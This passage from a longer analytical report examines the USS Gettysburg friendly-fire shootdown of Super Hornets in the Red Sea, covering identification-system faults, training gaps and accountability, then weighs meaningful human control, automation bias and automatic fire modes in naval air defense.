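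Both jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the watch team concluded that they were cruise missiles. An "unknown" track is one that nobody has identified, so the team had other reasons for calling these two hostile. Houthi cruise missiles had come towards the group earlier that night, and according to Business Insider there seemed to be some confusion over whether the attack had ended. If every friendly jet had landed, anything still flying towards the carrier was likely to be an enemy.

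A jet coming in to land also resembles a cruise missile in that it flies low and towards a ship. But a Super Hornet is much slower in the last part of its approach, at less than 150 knots. The public accounts do not give the speed or height of either jet when the crew fired, so it isn't clear how obvious that difference was.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The tanker's pilot and weapon systems officer saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed its target was a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. The pilot later wrote that he had watched it correct its course to point ahead of his jet, according to AVweb's *Super Hornet Pilot Recounts Friendly Fire Incident*. He and his colleague ejected. He heard a loud pop while under his parachute, which he took to be the missile exploding.

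The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then saw Gettysburg launch again. The pilot lit the afterburners and prepared to eject, but told his colleague to "give it one more second". They saw the motor burn out, and the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind them. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so the missile missed by roughly 60 to 120 feet, which agrees with The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet. The jet shook, and the missile exploded in the water.

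The Washington Times (2025) reports instead that the second missile deactivated before impact. The burned-out motor does not show that anyone disabled the missile, since an SM-2 normally coasts after its fuel runs out. The missile's failure to explode next to the jet is more puzzling, because an SM-2 can detonate without hitting its target. The pilot's maneuver may have kept the jet just far enough away, or the missile may have stopped receiving guidance from the ship.

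U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), calls it a "near miss". No account describes an order to abort the missile, so it seems more likely that the missile simply missed.

Some people in the strike group realized almost immediately that something was wrong. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu, the group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's code word to warn of possible friendly fire is "Bittersweet", but commanders understood what was happening too late to save the first jet.

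The battle watch captain, the officer running the strike group's watch, could have ordered the cruiser to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire, but did not do so for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts could be true if someone else made the calls, perhaps on a circuit that few people in the cruiser's combat information center were listening to.

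The five-minute delay probably mattered less for the second jet than its length suggests. Both launches fell between 11:25 and 11:26, so they were less than two minutes apart. To prevent the second, someone would have had to recognize the mistake and get an order to the right person in roughly a minute. But if the crew had kept firing at one missile a minute, they could have launched three more before the five minutes were up.

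The crew did not fire at the third aircraft, and the published accounts don't explain why. A crew member may have recognized it or heard the warning on the radio, or the crew may not have finished preparing the shot.

### Why the jets had no friendly label

A US warship automatically labels friendly aircraft in two main ways, through IFF and through PPLI (precise participant location and identification) messages, in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity over Link 16 without being asked. If either works, the aircraft should normally appear on the screen as a friend. Investigators found faults in how Gettysburg handled both.

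The IFF faults were intermittent. According to the passages that TWZ quotes, watchstanders reported old replies that stayed on the display, missing replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted military form of IFF), and tracks that spiraled. Replies also failed to match the tracks in CEC (Cooperative Engagement Capability), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A friendly jet could therefore have replied correctly without the reply being linked to its symbol on the screen.

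Defense-Aerospace cites an account that the ship's identification systems failed an average of 11 times a day, but it doesn't identify the account, so the figure is uncertain. Intermittent faults can be more dangerous than a complete failure because people may assume the system has recovered when it hasn't.

Few of these problems were new. Early in the deployment, the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to share and match tracks, according to Business Insider. Link 16 had been failing for weeks. But the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about the IFF faults. That night, the watchstanders who had just taken over did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

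Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm that belief can do. Suppose that ten friendly jets and one missile are flying towards the ship, and that IFF and Link 16, when they work, each independently fail to label a friendly jet 2 percent of the time.

Only one jet in 2,500 would then appear without either label, so an unlabeled track would be more than 99 percent likely to be the missile. If both systems are broken, all eleven tracks look the same, and each has only a 9 percent chance of being the missile. A crew who don't know about the faults will still act as if an unlabeled track is more than 99 percent likely to be the missile.

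The crew of the German frigate Hessen had made a similar mistake ten months earlier, but the people who could have identified their target were in another chain of command. Gettysburg's crew fired at jets from their own strike group, and at least one display in the group seems to have shown a contact correctly.

### Did the equipment contribute?

The public accounts conflict on whether equipment faults contributed. The Navy's summary attributes the shooting to too little joint training, weak teamwork across the strike group and a failure to speak up on the cruiser, and doesn't mention equipment. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the faults in IFF and in the Hawkeye's radar.

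The investigation cites the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and the PPLI problem in explaining why the decision to fire was wrong. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain and RAND researcher, told Task & Purpose that these deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking friendly aircraft properly and might misidentify them. The Aviationist may have meant only that the missiles and launchers worked, which they did.

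The equipment faults explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but not why the crew concluded they were missiles or why nobody stopped the shots in time. According to The Washington Times, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, though the newspaper does not list them.

Investigators also criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. That criticism is only partly fair, because nobody in a windowless room can see a jet at night, so the crew had to rely on displays. They could have checked the displays against other evidence, such as the carrier's landing schedule or a radio call to the pilots, but they first had to doubt the displays to think of doing so.

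### A cruiser that was rarely with its carrier

Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart over the whole deployment, so they were apart even more than usual in the weeks before their first strike together.

They had also missed much of the preparation. The ships were supposed to spend ten days sailing together before deploying, but the Navy cut this to two because it was short of oilers (ships that refuel others at sea) on the US East Coast. A strike group official told investigators that this left them no chance to find out that something did not work and try something else.

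Joint training would have helped because a crew can learn to run its own radar alone but needs another unit's aircraft to practice identifying them. Gettysburg's watchstanders could have learned how this air wing usually returned to the carrier and how its controllers talked. The air wing might have discovered that the cruiser sometimes lost the identities of the wing's jets, and warned its pilots.

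The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Other ships also joined groups late during the campaign, and none is known to have shot down a friendly jet. Lack of practice together made the mistake more likely, but it would not have happened without the faults and the bad timing.

### "Sufficient information and the time required"

The investigators' most important finding was that, despite all this, watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They said the watchstanders failed to provide forceful backup, the Navy's term for a subordinate or colleague speaking up to stop a mistaken action, even though the Navy had trained and certified them to do so.

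Destroyer captains described having seconds to respond to a missile. Gettysburg's crew faced that deadline only because they had already mistaken the jets for missiles. If they had still treated the tracks as unidentified aircraft, they could have taken longer to check.

Many of the chances to prevent the mistake had also passed before the tracks appeared. People had known about the faults for weeks and could have reported them, or told each new watch not to rely on a missing IFF reply. During the evening, someone could have obtained the return plan or counted the aircraft that had landed. The outgoing watch could have told its replacements about the faults.

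Forceful backup works only if someone has a doubt and tells a person who can act on it. On Gettysburg, many of the people who might have objected shared the captain's mistaken view of the situation. Others, such as the lawyer who saw the blue tracks, had better information but were on another ship. Investigators described "ineffective communication and informality" between the strike group's commanders and staff, so even a correct warning could easily have gone to the wrong place or sounded less urgent than it was.

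Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. But they found that he could have understood and addressed the faulty equipment and his watchstanders' lack of skill.

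This test is stricter than the one in the rules of engagement, because investigators looked at what the captain could have known as well as what he knew. A captain can therefore follow the rules and still be at fault for failing to find out that a supposed missile was a jet. The press has not quoted any finding on whether Hodges broke the rules of engagement.

Investigators also put some of the blame on the strike group's admiral, finding that he should have stepped in to prevent the second shot. The launches were so close together that he would have had to be following the engagement closely and have a direct way to stop it. He had a better chance of preventing both shots earlier that evening, when Hodges called to question the change of plan.

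Vice Admiral George Wikoff, a more senior commander, accepted part of the responsibility in his endorsement of the report. He wrote that he had not properly assessed the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its equipment and lack of proficiency. Each weakness may have seemed tolerable alone. A crew can manage without reliable IFF if Link 16 works and they know the flight plan, but Gettysburg's crew lacked all three.

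### Tiredness and expectation

Investigators cited "physiological and psychological factors" and noted that crew fatigue may also have played a role, according to Business Insider. The public accounts do not include how long anyone in the room had slept.

The crew could have been tired that night, even though the ship had been in the Red Sea for less than four days. They fired at about 2:25 a.m., when most people are least alert, after an evening with a strike and a Houthi attack. Some of those on watch had just taken over and may have slept beforehand, but people woken at that hour can be slow for a while.

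Expectation seems to explain this mistake better than tiredness does. The crew were new to the area, had fought off real weapons that night and had reason to think more might come. Tired people tend to miss things, but Gettysburg's crew noticed the jets and responded to them quickly. They mistook the jets for the weapons they were expecting.

### Repairs and redactions

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The lost jet cost about $60 million, according to Navy Times (2025). Another officer said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Other crews in the campaign, which involved more than 30 US surface warships, had therefore been fighting with versions of the same fault.

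It isn't clear whether the Navy analysts who reviewed ships' engagements had already noticed the IFF fault and underestimated it, or found it only after a jet was lost. The repairs were unfinished in December 2025, when the officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives, led by its tactics center for surface ships, but the officials did not describe them in detail. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to make sure future training includes lessons from accidents. A senior official admitted he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

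Software repairs should make it less likely that a friendly jet appears as unknown, and better training might make people quicker to object. But none of the measures officials described would give a cruiser more days with its carrier or provide the oilers needed for a full group sail. Another crew could still arrive a few days before a strike, unfamiliar with the air wing they have to protect.

The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day, according to Breaking Defense. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. A senior official said the consequences ranged from losing the qualification to stand watch to administrative procedures under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. He said he felt no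 obligation to publish the results.

It is unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. Captain John Lucas replaced him just over a month after the shootdown. Marine Corps Times and TWZ write that the Navy relieved Hodges, but the Navy uses that word both for firing a captain and for a routine handover. The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour.

Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda bombed it in 2000, argued that the public and Congress need to know the root causes of the Truman group's aircraft losses and who was held accountable. The jet's crew seem to have felt much the same. The pilot's account first became public when someone else posted it on social media, and investigators traced the leak to the frustration of the aircrew, who thought nobody was being held accountable or doing anything to stop it from happening again.

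## Was a person's approval a real check on the weapon?

USS Gettysburg's captain decided to fire on the jets, but this human approval did not protect the aircrews. An officer can have the authority to approve a launch and still have no way of knowing whether the symbol on the screen is a missile.

Diplomats and researchers discuss this problem as one of "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defense systems, cites an early argument by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

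### What a person needs in order to judge a shot

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also know enough about the situation around them and be able to question the system's suggestions. Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to stop an attack. These conditions help only if the crew also has reliable information and time to consider it.

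To catch a mistake, an officer needs information that doesn't come from the display that prompted the shot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a combat system misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 100 as a threat. If an officer checks each apparent threat by radio and against the flight plan, and catches nine mistakes in ten, one friendly aircraft in 1,000 is still in danger. If the officer just looks at the same symbol again, one in 100 is still in danger, even though a person approved every shot.

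Crews facing a slow drone usually had the time and power to refuse to fire, but they often lacked information. The crew of the German frigate Hessen had minutes to make a real decision about the American drone, but they made it on poor evidence. They did not know whose drone it was, and they may not have known how little an ally's silence meant.

With a ballistic missile, the captain has much better information, because hardly anything else moves like one, but only 9 to 20 seconds, which is too short to investigate how Aegis classified the track. The captain also has little real power to refuse, since not firing at a real missile could lead to the loss of the ship. But even a hurried approval can catch some dangers. One of the checks USS Carney's captain listed was whether anyone was on deck, which is unrelated to the target and which a crew can establish quickly.

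Gettysburg's captain had the power to refuse, and investigators found that the watchstanders had enough time to prevent the shootdown. But he had poor information, and his watchstanders did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests that the crew could not have known about some of the faults. He wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its investigation, and he relied on unnamed sources. In his account, three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the cruiser's command and decision software: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the watchstanders who analyze radar emissions. He says the Navy's engineers delivered the software with these faults and did not tell the crew.

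Officials later confirmed that the IFF problem affected other ships, but press accounts of the investigation do not confirm the rest of Eyer's explanation. He may be right even though the investigators said the captain could have understood and dealt with the faulty equipment. A captain can notice that IFF keeps failing and warn every watch about it without knowing the software fault behind it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the military certify such systems before awarding a contract, so that officials know when a system is most likely to fail. Certification would have helped Gettysburg's crew only if someone had told them the results. Teams also rarely stay together. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that "it's a miracle" if the same team trains together through every phase and then deploys.

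### Has the operator's control become nominal?

Bode and Watts think air defense operators have already lost much of their control. They cataloged 28 systems and studied five shootdowns, three of airliners and two of allied military aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling weapons to passively supervising them. The remaining job is small but "impossibly complex", because a person who has done little for hours must suddenly judge the output of a system that works faster than people can follow. They warn that governments have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly debating it.

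Bode and Watts say that when the machine sets the pace, the difference between a system that needs approval before firing and one that fires unless someone vetoes the shot can disappear in practice. This seems too strong for a warship. If an officer freezes, the shot is delayed only if the system needs approval, and that delay could lead to the loss of the ship or save a pilot's life.

Their evidence is also limited to shootdowns that went wrong, so it cannot show how often operators prevented a mistaken one. The Red Sea seems to offer examples of such successes, and Bradley Martin, the retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that crews were "by and large" handling their engagements correctly.

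That record is weaker evidence of a real check than it appears. If nearly everything a crew considers shooting at is a Houthi weapon, a crew that approved every shot without thinking would also be right nearly every time. A better measure is how often officers refused a shot that the system or a watchstander had proposed, and how often they were right to refuse. The Navy has not published either figure.

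The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, puts more weight on limits that people set before a weapon fires. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes close-in guns that can select and fire on targets by themselves. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC accepts that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, and that a person supervises almost all of them and can intervene. But it argues that these practices do not remove every legal and humanitarian concern.

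The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. ICRC (2026) calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the weapons' use. It also calls for effective supervision and a way to switch the weapons off in time, and would confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects. An earlier ICRC recommendation, *Autonomous weapons*, says that the limits on time, area and scale should help a person exercise judgment over a specific attack.

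Phalanx fits most of these limits well, since it fires at objects very close to the ship and a crew can switch it off. The condition about civilians is harder to meet, because a destroyer escorting merchant ships always has civilian objects nearby. A strict reading could rule out automatic fire on the missions where attacks were most likely. The civilian condition also would not have protected the Super Hornets, which were military aircraft. Limits on time and place could have protected them, for example by requiring crews to suspend automatic fire whenever the carrier's jets were returning.

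Supporters of supervised automation reply that a person who approves narrow criteria in advance is already exercising control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) lend this view some support. They doubt that one standard can fit every autonomous weapon, and suggest that milder forms of human control might be enough for certain defensive systems. But they do not accept every form of advance approval, and they criticize a Dutch proposal for leaving a weapon without human restraint once it is deployed, especially among civilians.

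An article in War on the Rocks argues that having a person in the loop sometimes gives worse results than leaving the person out, and cites a ship's self-defense system in autonomous mode as one example. The argument is strong for a ballistic missile, because a person can add little to a good rule in nine seconds. It is much weaker for a drone, because nobody has a rule that reliably distinguishes a drone from a light aircraft with a broken transponder.

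Officers who have spoken publicly about the Red Sea draw different lessons, mostly about people and equipment. Martin credits the crews. The former destroyer captain sees "a lot of luck" in crews having to be "right and perfect 24/7", which suggests that he would not count on their record lasting. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) quotes Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who wrote that a better assessment of the Truman group's risks "would have inspired a questioning attitude". He wants people to be better at doubting what they see, which leaves the decision with them.

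### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

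Repetition can make this worse. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The comparison fits approving shots poorly, since even Carney's crew had only 51 engagements in six months. It better fits routine tasks such as discarding clutter or querying the same friendly jets every day.

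The Army's Patriot missile system shows that a person's ability to override a weapon may be a weak check on it. Patriot's manufacturer described it as having automated operations that a person could override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In 2003, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft, Breaking Defense reports. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for 35 years, concluded that poor training turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". A poorly trained crew can still override the system but doesn't know when it should.

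People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* warns about both this and excessive trust, and Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as their example of harm from a bias against automation. In the best-known Aegis accident, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

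The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's recordings later showed that Aegis had tracked it largely correctly. The airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but watchstanders reported that it was descending. One also reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the flight had started. Navy investigators concluded that people under stress had made the data fit the attack they expected.

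Gettysburg's crew made both kinds of mistake. They trusted IFF and Link 16 too much and treated the missing friendly label as evidence, which is close to an error of omission. But the display showed the tracks as "unknown", and the watch team itself decided that they were missiles.

If Eyer's informants are right, some evidence that the jet was friendly also reached the cruiser. One watchstander received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the crew reduced radar coverage for the helicopter. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier also called the jet friendly over the air defense circuit, but not forcefully enough to be heard above everything else.

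So telling crews to distrust their displays is not a safe remedy. Gettysburg's crew needed to be more suspicious of a missing IFF reply, while the crew of Vincennes needed to look again at a correct altitude reading. A crew has to know how each piece of equipment tends to fail to judge which response is right.

### Would an automatic mode have spared the jets?

An automatic mode could have saved the Super Hornets or fired on them sooner, depending on the rule the crew had loaded and what Aegis had recorded about each jet. Neither is public, so any answer depends on assumptions.

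The invented doctrine statement in the section on automation applies only to tracks faster than 400 knots. A Super Hornet flies at less than 150 knots in the last part of its approach, so under that statement Aegis would have ignored it. In that case the crew caused the mistake by identifying a track as a missile when it was much too slow to be one. But the second jet was about a minute behind the first, and either could have been flying faster when the crew fired.

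A rule could instead depend on the identity a watchstander gives a track. Eyer says an operator mistakenly labeled the first jet a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. If Aegis had been set to engage every track with that label, it would have launched sooner than the captain did, based on the same mistake.

Another safeguard should work in every mode. According to Eyer, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch, and the system will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. Whether a person or a rule had ordered the shot, the jet's reply would have stopped it if the reply had got through, but not if the reply was stuck in the software.

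Waiting could still have helped if the fault was intermittent. If each query independently had an even chance of getting a usable reply, one query would save the jet half the time and four would save it 94 percent of the time, since the jet would be lost only if all four failed. An automatic launch would have left less time for the later queries. But if the software was blocking every reply, more queries would not have helped.

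The crew would also have needed to leave automatic fire on. A careful captain would switch it off while jets were landing, but people on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft were already aboard the carrier. That mistaken belief, which led them to fire, could also have led them to leave automatic fire on.

| Premise | Likely result in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| The jets were slower than the rule's minimum speed | No launch, so both jets are spared |
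| The rule engages any track that a watchstander has labeled a missile | The same mistake, but sooner |
| The rule engages fast, low tracks without a friendly reply, the jets are fast enough and their replies are stuck | A launch at both jets, and perhaps at the third |
| A friendly reply gets through | No launch in any mode |
| The crew switch automatic fire off for the landings | The decision stays with the captain |

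Eyer's account makes the third row look more plausible. He says that when a strike group is under attack, the defending ships must kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This standard is much looser than hostile intent, and he does not cite the order it comes from. A doctrine statement written that way would make every friendly aircraft with a stuck reply a target.

The third Super Hornet is the best evidence that keeping a person in the decision did some good. The crew targeted the jet but did not fire, whereas an automatic rule would have fired once the jet met its criteria. Even if the crew held fire only because they were slow to prepare the shot, the delay would support keeping a person in the decision, because it gave other people a chance to notice the mistake.

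Given these premises, automatic fire would have been safer only if the rule had excluded returning jets by their speed, height or position. That protection would have depended on the person writing the rule, who would have needed to understand how the air wing flew. Gettysburg's crew were poorly placed to write it because they did not know the return plan.

### If missiles were easy to recognize, did approval cost anything?

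Requiring a person's approval had little downside when the target was easy to identify, which was largely the case for ballistic missiles arriving one at a time. In other cases, identifying the target was the hard part of the decision. Hessen's crew and Gettysburg's crew would both have had an easy decision if they had known what they were looking at.

A quick approval may also prevent very few mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 tracks that look like ballistic missiles is something else, and an officer catches half of these mistakes. Approval would then prevent an average of 0.05 wrong shots per 1,000 tracks. If one in 20 low, unidentified tracks near a carrier is a friendly aircraft, the same officer would prevent 25 wrong shots per 1,000 tracks, or 500 times as many. These numbers are invented, but friendly aircraft do resemble low-flying threats more often than they resemble ballistic missiles.

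Separate approvals could use up most of the warning time when several ballistic missiles arrive together, and would probably prevent almost no mistakes. The crew usually has time to get approval before firing at a lone drone, and the risk of hitting friendly forces is much higher in that case.

Cruise missiles leave little time for a person to check the decision to fire. A sea-skimming missile can reach the ship about 90 seconds after it appears, and the crew can mistake a jet returning to its carrier for one. They may need all of that time to defend the ship, but it may also be the only time they have to find out whether the track is a friendly jet.
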